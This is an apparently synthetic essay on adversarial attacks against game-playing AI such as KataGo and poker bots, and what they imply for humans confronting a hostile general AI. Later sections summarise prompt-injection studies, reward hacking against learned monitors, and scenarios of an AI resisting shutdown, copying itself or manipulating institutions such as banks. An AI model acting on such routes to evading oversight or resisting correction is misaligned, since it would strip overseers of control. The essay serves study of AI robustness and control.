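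A common test for two-player no-limit hold'em, called local best response, searches a few moves ahead and estimates the rest with a simple rule. Timbers and colleagues cite a program against which this test gained from 496 to 3,763 units, depending on which bet sizes the attacker could consider. Each attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so the largest gain is the most informative. It means the program was at least five times as exploitable as a player who always folds. Against another program, the result ranged from a loss of 867 units to a gain of 46. A researcher who tried only the bet sizes that lost might have concluded that this program was hard to exploit.

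*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) shows how little a direct match can reveal. It presents a program that plays this card game, which was designed for AI competitions, once the decks are built. The program samples possible hidden cards and searches for a good plan for the turn. Under official time limits, its strictest version won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, the reigning champion, which doesn't search.

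Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies of ByteRL and of two versions of his own program, with these results:

| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate at the end of training | Highest rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 samples of the hidden cards | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 samples of the hidden cards | 69.3% | 74.5% |

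Programs that were almost even against each other therefore differed by up to 28 percentage points against a trained attacker. This isn't an exact comparison, because the match and the attacks used somewhat different settings. The version that used more samples also did worse, but each version faced only one attack run, so the difference may be chance. The attackers started from an existing policy and may have become good players in general. The result still supports the view that search makes programs harder to exploit, although the attackers won most of their games against programs that used search.

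Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods for training programs to play two-player fighting video games. Programs trained against a varied population of opponents were harder to exploit than one trained by ordinary single-player reinforcement learning, but a dedicated attacker eventually learned to beat every program in the comparison.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over a map of Europe, though the programs played a version without messages. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested each program by having one attacker play against six copies of it. Two of the new training methods produced programs that were less exploitable than those trained to imitate human games when the attackers were built from only a few samples. The advantage was less clear against the best attackers the researchers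 found. A method can therefore seem to improve robustness just because the test is weak.

Samvelyan (2024) searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays a football video game, without training an attacker. His method, MADRID, divides the field into 160 cells and, for each cell, looks for a situation with the ball there that TiZero handles badly. It repeatedly makes small changes to a situation and measures how much better a reference program does there than TiZero. The worst cases for TiZero go into an archive and become starting points for further changes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that the archive includes situations that TiZero handles badly because of the offside rule.

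MADRID can find many different errors this way, while a trained attacker tends to converge on one. But MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere, and an error is a blind spot in the sense used for KataGo only if an opponent can create the situation in a normal game.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) gave the adversary even more power by letting it remove some of the victim's legal actions. In a family of small poker games, its removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The victims didn't recover with more training. This shows that they were brittle, but it doesn't help estimate how often ordinary opponents could find a blind spot, because no poker player can take away an opponent's option to call.

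### Chess, failed attacks and publication bias

Chess is the most conspicuous gap in this evidence, because no one appears to have published an attack on a top chess program comparable to the ring attack. The closest test is *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which looked for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that uses the same kind of search as KataGo. The researchers compared the program's evaluations of 400,000 positions with its evaluations of their mirror images, and with those it gave after a forced move or after the move it recommended. They also created 200,000 positions without pawns, which should keep the same value when the board is rotated or reflected.

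If a program evaluates two equivalent positions very differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Comparing equivalent positions can therefore reveal errors in a program that is stronger than any human expert. But such an error may not affect the program's choice of move, and an opponent may have no way to reach the position. The test can find candidate blind spots, but someone would still have to show that an opponent can win by exploiting them.

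It isn't clear whether chess programs are safer. Chess has a smaller board, and a search can often reach the point where a tactical mistake loses material. In Go, capturing a ring of KataGo's stones may take dozens of moves, with far more legal moves at each turn. But researchers may simply have put less effort into attacking chess programs.

Published attacks probably succeed more often than attacks in general. Failed attacks are less interesting results, and reviewers can reasonably ask whether more training would have helped. Nobody knows the real figures, but if half of all attacks succeeded and successful ones were three times as likely to be published, 75% of published attacks would be successes.

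Papers about successful attacks sometimes report failed ones too. The pass attack stopped working when KataGo searched a little, and two of the three sumo robots resisted the kneeling adversary. These failures are informative because the same researchers succeeded elsewhere with similar methods, so lack of skill probably wasn't the cause. They still don't show that the victims were safe from other attacks.

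Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit, so selection bias affects their result less than it would if they had picked an easy target. The existing studies justify expecting weaknesses in a self-play program that nobody has attacked, but they are too few and too varied to show what percentage of such programs have them.

### Poker methods that aim at equilibrium

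The most successful methods for reducing exploitability come from poker. The standard one is counterfactual regret minimization. For every decision a player might face, the program keeps track of the regret for each action, meaning how much more it would have won so far by always taking that action there. It weights each case by how likely the cards and the opponent were to lead to that decision. Its next policy then chooses action a with probability

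p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

Here R⁺ is the regret, with negative values replaced by zero, and the sum is over all available actions. If the regrets are −5 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, the program calls 25% of the time, raises 75% of the time and never folds. If no action has positive regret, it can choose at random. As in fictitious play, the average policy approaches an equilibrium.

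In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a variant of this method on two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. They reduced exploitability to less than one thousandth of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for always folding. Such low exploitability is a much stronger result than a high win rate because it covers every possible opponent. They could calculate the exact figure because the game was small enough, with about 10^14 decision points. Variants of the method also converge much faster than improved forms of fictitious play in most large games, according to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*.

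No-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points, so a program can't store a regret for each one. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, first computed a plan for a simplified version of the game with a limited set of bet sizes, then worked out the later part of each hand in more detail during play. In January 2017, it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

During the match, the professionals looked for bet sizes that Libratus's plan handled badly. Each night, Libratus computed responses to some of the bets that they had used most often and that differed most from those in its plan, then added these responses to the plan. Its opponents' attempts to exploit it therefore determined which gaps it filled first. Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but this result doesn't show how much the nightly repairs contributed.

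Many of these methods must track every hand the opponent might hold, which limits where they can be used. Rubin points out that this is manageable in hold'em, which has 1,326 possible pairs of cards, but not in Legends of Code and Magic, where the opponent's hidden cards can be arranged in about 2^101 ways at the start of the battle. Li and colleagues add that such solvers usually don't scale to games in which a move combines many separate choices.

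Playing close to equilibrium also gives up profit against weak opponents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to study an opponent's earlier hands and adapt. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from a set of weak players, while a program trained only against a pool of its own past versions won about 0.5. The adaptive program gave up little against an equilibrium opponent. But adapting may give an opponent a new way to mislead the program, for instance by playing badly in small pots and then changing style in a large one.

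DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, applies a related idea to Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. DeepNash doesn't use search. During training, it is penalized for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty stops the players from endlessly cycling through responses to each other, so their policies converge. The resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, each repetition ends closer to an equilibrium.

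DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games against expert human players, which is good evidence that its method can produce strong play in a game far too large for the poker solvers. But its convergence proof assumes exact calculations rather than a neural network's approximations, and 50 games against people can't show that exploitability is low.

### Training against a population

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, extend fictitious play to programs that learn by reinforcement learning. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes PSRO as a general framework for such methods. A typical version works like this:

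1. Start with a small population of policies and play them against one another.
2. Use the table of results to find an equilibrium mix of the population.
3. Freeze that mix and train a new policy to beat it.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the best response is paper, so paper is added. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play only paper, so scissors is added next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each equally often. No strategy beats that mix, so the process ends. In a large game, step 3 only approximates a best response, so failing to find an improvement doesn't prove that none exists.

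Ding found some fighting-game programs harder to exploit, including one trained with PSRO and one trained in a league like AlphaStar's. *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that methods that improve a policy in small steps often get stuck in the cyclic part of a game, which is one reason to train against a population of opponents rather than a single one.

Training against a population of strategies helps only if the population is varied enough. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if it contains every strategy in one cluster of the spinning top, any new strategy that beats the whole population must belong to a higher cluster. A smaller population may lack the strategy that would have revealed the new one's weakness.

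"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested whether larger populations avoid cycling, using tables of results between about 1,000 players. The test repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, while those above a critical size reached the best player in almost every game that people play for fun. In the chess data, a starting population of 50 was enough. No size worked in the Disc game, an artificial game built to be cyclic.

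These experiments used a fixed list of players, so they did not require discovering new strategies. The critical size for full-sized Go could be far larger than 50, and Czarnecki and colleagues say there is no simple way to find it without going through the entire game tree.

Population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best, doesn't guarantee variety either. If all the good agents share a blind spot, copying them preserves it. AlphaStar's league countered this with its exploiters, which used most of the training compute.

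### Why none of this has fixed Go

No one appears to have published a case in which a Go program of KataGo's strength was trained with one of these methods and attempts to exploit it then failed. The poker methods mainly deal with hidden information, which Go doesn't have. KataGo fails because it misjudges positions, and a regret calculation that used the same network to evaluate rings would repeat the mistake.

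PSRO addresses the problem more directly because it trains each new policy to find a weakness. But the original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Adding a hundred policies at that rate would take more than five times the compute used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. Later attacks could start from earlier ones, and one such attack took only 293 GPU-days. At that rate, a hundred would still take about 70% as much compute as the network, not counting the compute needed to train the defender.

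The mix of policies that PSRO produces might not help much either. A rock-paper-scissors player becomes safe by mixing three choices that are each easy to beat, because no single response beats all three. But the ring attack works to some degree on many different Go programs, so an attacker could still use it against a defender that picked one of them at random before each game.

The nine rounds of attack and defense by Tseng and colleagues came closest to testing a population method on Go. Their victim always trained against the latest adversary, though games against earlier ones stayed in its data for a time. PSRO would instead have trained it against a mix of adversaries chosen to be as hard as possible to beat. A wider population might have exposed more kinds of rings in each round. Researchers would still need to freeze the finished program and train new adversaries against it from several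 starting points to find out whether the wider population had helped.

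## What the game results imply for an AI facing human institutions

The defeats of KataGo and OpenAI Five suggest a hopeful argument about more capable AI. If an amateur can beat a Go program that no professional can match, people might also be able to stop an AI that was working against governments, companies or armies. The argument has four premises:

1. Systems with great strategic strength have had gaps that an opponent could exploit.
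2. A general AI able to plan against human institutions would have such gaps too.
3. People could find one in time.
4. Using it would change the outcome of the conflict.

The games directly support only the claim that strong systems have had gaps, and most of that support comes from Go. OpenAI Five's losses are weaker evidence because the winners were mostly experts. AlphaStar's losses add little because nobody showed that it was superhuman. The other three premises depend on how a general AI would differ from a game program and how a real conflict would differ from a game.

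### Casper's Achilles heel hypothesis

Stephen Casper defended a version of the second premise in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), two years before the attacks on KataGo were published. He disputes the assumption that people could never reliably outsmart a superintelligent AI, and hypothesizes that even a highly successful agent can have an Achilles heel. He defines this as a faulty way of making decisions that people can introduce through design or training, that persists over time, and that causes failures in rare situations while barely affecting normal performance.

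KataGo's trouble with rings resembles the flaws Casper is interested in, because it persisted, rarely mattered in ordinary games, and made KataGo lose when an opponent exploited it. But KataGo misjudges a type of position, while Casper's interest is in flaws in the rule an agent uses to choose between actions.

One of his examples is a game against an opponent who predicts the agent's choices. The agent can pay nothing and leave, or pick one of two boxes. Before each round, the opponent puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other. Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory, which considers only what its choice will cause and treats the contents of the boxes as already settled. If it thinks there is a probability p that the −$1 is in box A, it calculates

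value of A = 3 − 4p

value of B = 4p − 1

These values add up to $2, so the better box always seems to be worth at least $1. The agent therefore keeps playing, and against a perfect predictor it loses $1 every round.

The trick works only if the opponent can predict the agent well. If the opponent predicts correctly in a share q of the rounds, the agent averages 3 − 4q dollars per round, so it loses money only if q is above 75%. The adversaries that beat KataGo could predict its moves by querying its network. People in conflict with a more capable AI might have no comparable way to predict it.

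An advanced AI might also remove such a flaw. Casper notes that in a related puzzle, an agent using causal decision theory would want to rewrite its own code to stop following that theory. His definition requires the weakness to be stable, and it would not be, at least in an AI that can modify itself.

If people deliberately built a weakness into an AI, they would not have to search for one, which matters for the third premise. Casper counts corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people switch it off or change its goals, as a possible Achilles heel. Accepting a shutdown is usually a bad decision given the AI's current goals, but people would want the AI to accept it. He reviews several proposals for making an AI corrigible and finds that each depends on conditions that may not hold, such as a correct model of what the AI should value.

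His hypothesis is also weaker than the hopeful argument requires. It is true unless developers could rarely or never build a highly capable AI with such a flaw, but the argument works only if the particular AI that people are fighting has one.

A commenter on Casper's LessWrong summary, *The Achilles Heel Hypothesis for AI*, proposed philosophical puzzles as a last defense against a hostile AI and gave them about a 0.1% chance of working. Another commenter objected that an AI vulnerable to such puzzles would probably get stuck on them without any help, and that they would hardly slow down the more worrying kind of AI. This is a strong objection to relying on any simple trap, because an AI powerful enough to threaten institutions would already have dealt with many difficult situations, so its remaining flaws would probably be ones it seldom encountered.

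### Why a general AI might differ from KataGo

A frozen copy of KataGo can repeat the mistake that lost it a ring of stones, but a general AI might remember the defeat, read an explanation of it and change its plans. A narrow program can also do some of this if its developers arrange it. The poker program Libratus, for example, filled gaps in its strategy overnight.

A general AI could also look for its own weaknesses before a conflict by training attackers against copies of itself. Nine rounds of this kind of attack and defense on KataGo still left weaknesses, but the researchers had a limited budget and used one basic method. A more capable AI could invent other methods.

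Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines the claim that sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable because exploitability would interfere with acting competently. This claim is one step in a longer argument that such systems would maximize expected utility, meaning they would choose whatever gives the best average result by their own goals. Bales thinks the longer argument fails.

KataGo plays extremely well and is still exploitable, so skill alone does not rule out exploitable flaws. Its flaw almost never made it lose during training, so there was little pressure to remove it. But an AI in a long conflict with people would face opponents who were looking for its flaws, and each flaw they used would give it a reason to change. The claim that a highly capable AI would be hard to exploit is therefore more plausible for an AI that keeps learning than for a frozen program.

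Adam Gleave, who worked on the KataGo attacks and founded the research organization FAR.AI, expects the problem to persist. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that machine learning systems are exploitable by default, and that none doing a nontrivial task is known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. It gives these probabilities for when researchers will solve the problem:

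| When researchers make AI systems robust | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

By these figures, there is an 80% chance that AI will transform the world while it is still exploitable. The standard for a solution is fairly low. Attackers must be unable in practice to cause a catastrophe by exploiting an AI, even if they can still trick it into, say, giving them 10% more in a trade. The figures are subjective and predate most of the research on whether longer reasoning helps.

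The essay also describes how defenders might eventually win. For a long time, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another, including a 1975 standard that fell in 1999, but its 2001 replacement is still secure as far as anyone knows. AI security could develop the same way if a strong defense exists and someone finds it. An AI might also learn to recognize attacks as they happen, though this would let an attacker influence what it learns.

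### Are more capable language models harder to exploit?

Language models are the most general AI systems available, so they provide the best current evidence on whether generality removes exploitable blind spots. Much of the research concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other document that a model reads while working for someone else. A robust model ignores those instructions and continues its task.

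Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded if it met the scenario's requirements, which usually meant that the model took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

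More capable models resisted attacks only slightly better. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the attackers' success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, larger models resisted better, with attackers succeeding 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training seem to matter more than its general capability.

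*Agent Against Agent* (2026) found a similar pattern using an automated attacker that had up to ten tries. On one set of tasks, the attacker succeeded 93.3% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 3.3% against Claude Opus 4.5. More capable GPT models resisted better than smaller ones. The low rate for Opus is encouraging, and newer models may do better still, but Dziemian and colleagues found that even against the most robust models, successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attackers beat Opus at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

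Several of the researchers who attacked KataGo also studied whether size alone makes a model robust, and found that it doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of very different sizes for simple tasks such as detecting spam, without teaching them to resist attacks. On movie reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, making a model more than 50 times larger increased the attack's success rate.

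Making a model larger can also protect it much more against one attack than another. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of the Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. The larger version reduced exploitability per unit of the attacker's computing power by a factor of 19.7 for an attack that needs a lot of computation, but by a factor of only 2.6 for a simpler attack. An attacker can choose the method that needs less computation, so the smaller improvement matters more.

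Howe and colleagues also compared the computation that attackers and defenders need. When both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often. Suppose the computation needed for a successful attack grows with the square root of the computation used for defense. A defender who quadruples their computation then only doubles what the attacker needs. Attackers had this kind of advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as models got larger, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

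### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without retraining them, much like giving KataGo more search. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how longer reasoning affected attacks on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. On many tasks with clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks, so the result is better evidence of general robustness than a fix for one known attack would be.

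Longer reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could often word a request for help with something harmful so that it did not clearly break the model's policy, and human judges disagreed about some of these cases. An AI dealing with governments and companies would face many ambiguous situations, so the results on arithmetic may not carry over.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in open models. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. These are some of their approximate results:

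| Model | What the researchers counted as robust | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Ignoring an injected instruction | 35% | 75% |
| QwQ-32B | Keeping a secret | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusing a harmful request | 70% | 70% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Keeping injected instructions out of its reasoning | 90% | below 20% |

In the last row, the researchers examined the reasoning itself and disregarded the final answer. If each token has a small chance p of containing something an attacker could use, and this chance doesn't depend on earlier tokens, the chance that it happens at least once in L tokens is

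1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is an independent 0.01% chance per token, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Whether an occurrence does any harm depends on what the attacker wants and whether anyone else can read the reasoning or the occurrence triggers an action. If opponents obtained an AI's long written plans during a conflict, those plans could reveal secrets.

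*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained more. The hypothesis fits KataGo's trouble with rings, which were rare in its training games and which even a very large search did not always solve.

These studies suggest that current general models still have gaps, and that good training and longer reasoning can make some of them much harder to exploit. They provide less evidence about strategic blind spots. A typical failure in the competition was marking an important email as read, which is far from losing a conflict with a government. An AI in such a conflict would still have to read reports and messages that its opponents could have written, so the same kind of weakness could matter, but it is unknown whether it would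 lead to a serious defeat.

### What the game attackers had

The people who beat the game programs had several advantages that they might not have against a general AI.

| Advantage | In the games | Against a general AI |
|---|---|---|
| A copy to practice on | Anyone could download KataGo | The developer might have one, but the AI could have changed since |
| Many attempts | The public played thousands of games against OpenAI Five | There might be time for only a few |
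| Cheap failures | A lost game cost almost nothing | A failed attack could cost lives or reveal the plan |
| An opponent that doesn't adapt | The program stayed the same | The AI could learn from each attempt |
| A clear result | Every game had a winner | It might take months to tell whether an attack had worked |

A copy is probably the most valuable of these, because an attacker can practice on it freely without alerting the target. "AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems" distinguishes three levels of access an attacker may have: a general idea of how a system works, the ability to query it, or its full code and weights. A company whose own AI had turned against it could have more access to an earlier copy than the KataGo adversaries had to their victim. Outsiders, including most governments, might have only the lowest level.

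Without a copy of the AI, people would have to practice on a different one and hope the attack carried over. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by trying successful attacks from their competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. But none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same family as Opus, were the only others to succeed against Opus more than 10% of the time.

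This counts against the third premise, because an AI capable of challenging institutions would probably be stronger than anything people could practice on. Their best substitute might be a closely related system or a recent version of the same one. Even then, an attack might work only some of the time. Many of the attacks in the competition failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally beaten.

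A government in conflict with an AI might also have little time to find its weaknesses. Players used KataGo for nearly four years before anyone published the ring attack, and finding it took a long training run. GamesBeat reports that OpenAI Five's public opponents needed 459 games to win one. A government might not get that many attempts, so it would need to find a weakness before the conflict began.

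However, people could also use AI systems to search for weaknesses in other AI systems, as the automated attacker in *Agent Against Agent* did. Researchers could run such searches on every powerful model before its release, when failures would do little harm and the model can't respond. This may be the most practical lesson of the Go research, though an AI that detected the tests might behave differently in them.

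### How much repeated attempts help

OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 competitive games in the Arena, or 0.58%. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Someone who could keep trying would be much more likely to succeed than someone who had only one chance. At the Arena rate, one attempt has a 0.58% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 44% chance of at least one success, and reaching 90% would take about 396 attempts.

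The Arena games were not independent. Engadget reported that one team had ten of the 42 wins, so the chance of winning depended heavily on the players and their plan.

Suppose 0.83% of teams had a plan that won 70% of the time, and the rest had no chance. The average win rate would still be about 0.58%. If 100 randomly chosen teams played once each, the chance of at least one win would still be 44%. But if one randomly chosen team played 100 times, its chance of winning at least once would be only 0.83%, because repeating a hopeless plan doesn't help. A government that kept trying variations of one plan would be more like the single team. Its chances would improve if it tried very different plans or learned from its failures, as the team with ten wins may have done.

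The AI could also learn from failed attempts against it. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, starting from 0.58%, the chance that any attempt would ever succeed would be only about 1.2%, even with unlimited attempts.

A failure might also prevent any further attempts. If this happens with probability r after each failure, the overall chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p) · r)

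If each attempt has a 0.58% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attempts, the chance of eventually succeeding is about 5.5%. If the first failure always ends the attempts, the chance falls to 0.58%.

The Arena's loss rate comes from mostly casual teams playing a restricted version of Dota 2, so it doesn't estimate anyone's chance against a general AI. But the calculation shows how much the third premise depends on circumstances. With the same 0.58% chance of winning on the first attempt, the overall chance can be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, depending on how many attempts people get, how varied those attempts are and how the opponent responds.

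### Would one defeat end the conflict?

A defeat affected only the game in which it happened. Capturing a large ring usually decides a game of Go, though Kellin Pelrine once captured one and still lost on points. OpenAI Five lost to the same team ten times and kept playing other teams as before.

An AI opposing human institutions might lose some money, a computer network or control of a factory and still carry on. If it could copy itself, shutting down one copy might achieve little. It could also learn from the defeat, which would make the same weakness harder to exploit again. People might therefore want to save a good exploit for when it would matter most, but waiting could make them less sure that it still worked.

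Finding one weakness could matter much more if the AI's plan depended on a long chain of steps than if it had several independent routes to its goal. Suppose the plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working. The whole plan then has a 60% chance of working. If people find a weakness that reduces one step to 50%, the plan's chance falls to about 32%. But if the AI has five independent routes, each with a 60% chance of working, it has a 99% chance of reaching its goal. Blocking one route completely would reduce this only to 97%.

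A small defeat could also be decisive if it revealed what the AI was doing while people still controlled its hardware and power supply. They could then shut it down without having to outplay it again. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible early in a conflict, before the AI has secured backups or other ways to reach its goal. Beating a program at a game is not evidence that people would get such an opportunity.

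### Gaps in human institutions

The Go results can also support a pessimistic conclusion. An adversary with little general skill beat a much stronger opponent by searching for its particular weaknesses, and an AI could search for weaknesses in human institutions the same way. "AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems" points out that human intelligence doesn't prevent manipulation, citing cult members who have lost their possessions, freedom or even lives.

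An AI in conflict with a human institution might have several of the advantages that attackers had against the game programs. A bank's procedures for approving payments, for example, change slowly, and many of its employees follow the same procedures. An AI could study published rules, rehearse against simulated employees and send thousands of messages with little effort, and only a few of those messages would need to work.

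AI systems may already be better than people at some searches of this kind. *Agent Against Agent* notes that human attackers succeeded on about 1% of first attempts in one test of prompt injection, averaged over many models. Its automated attacker beat GPT-4o-mini 81% of the time within ten tries. The comparison is uneven, since the automated attacker had more tries and GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable model on that test. But ten independent attempts at the human rate would produce a success only about 10% of the time, so the extra tries alone probably don't explain the gap.

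Institutions have defenses that a Go program with fixed weights lacks. Their staff can become suspicious, suspend a procedure or ask someone in another department. Courts and banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transaction. These defenses work best when the attack is slow enough for people to notice and the damage is reversible.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers increasingly want to use AI systems to train and monitor other AI systems. The FAR.AI essay calls the monitoring system a helper and treats flaws in helpers as a greater worry than flaws in the main system. If the helper scores the main system's answers during training, training rewards any answer that gets a high score, including answers that exploit the helper's mistakes. The main system can learn to exploit these mistakes without intending to, just as KataGo's adversary could learn to beat it without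 understanding Go.

This has already happened. Models that score text have given high marks to gibberish, and one simulated robot learned to make its human judges think it was grasping an object when it wasn't. The essay rates the risk as high for methods that train an AI on a learned score and lower for methods that imitate human examples. It also rates the risk as fairly low for tools that only inspect a finished system, because training doesn't directly reward the system for fooling them.

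Repeated inspections can weaken that protection. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, and the developer changes the system and tries again after each rejection. If the results are independent, the check has a 64% chance of approving a dangerous version at least once in 20 tries. According to the essay, developers will probably do something like this because they will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system after one failed check.

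In *Exploitable by Default*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave says that even making Go programs very difficult to attack would be little consolation for anyone trying to secure general-purpose AI. *Beyond the Board* similarly infers that robustness will be harder to achieve in more complicated settings. That seems likely, though general models can use written rules and explanations that a Go program can't.

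If researchers never fix these blind spots, an AI that wants to help people could be exploitable too. The FAR.AI essay warns that hostile governments or other AI systems could trick it into acting against the people it serves. It suggests that the threat of retaliation might deter some attackers, as it does between nuclear powers. But this deterrence would be unstable, because it is often hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack, and many more groups could launch one than could launch a nuclear strike.
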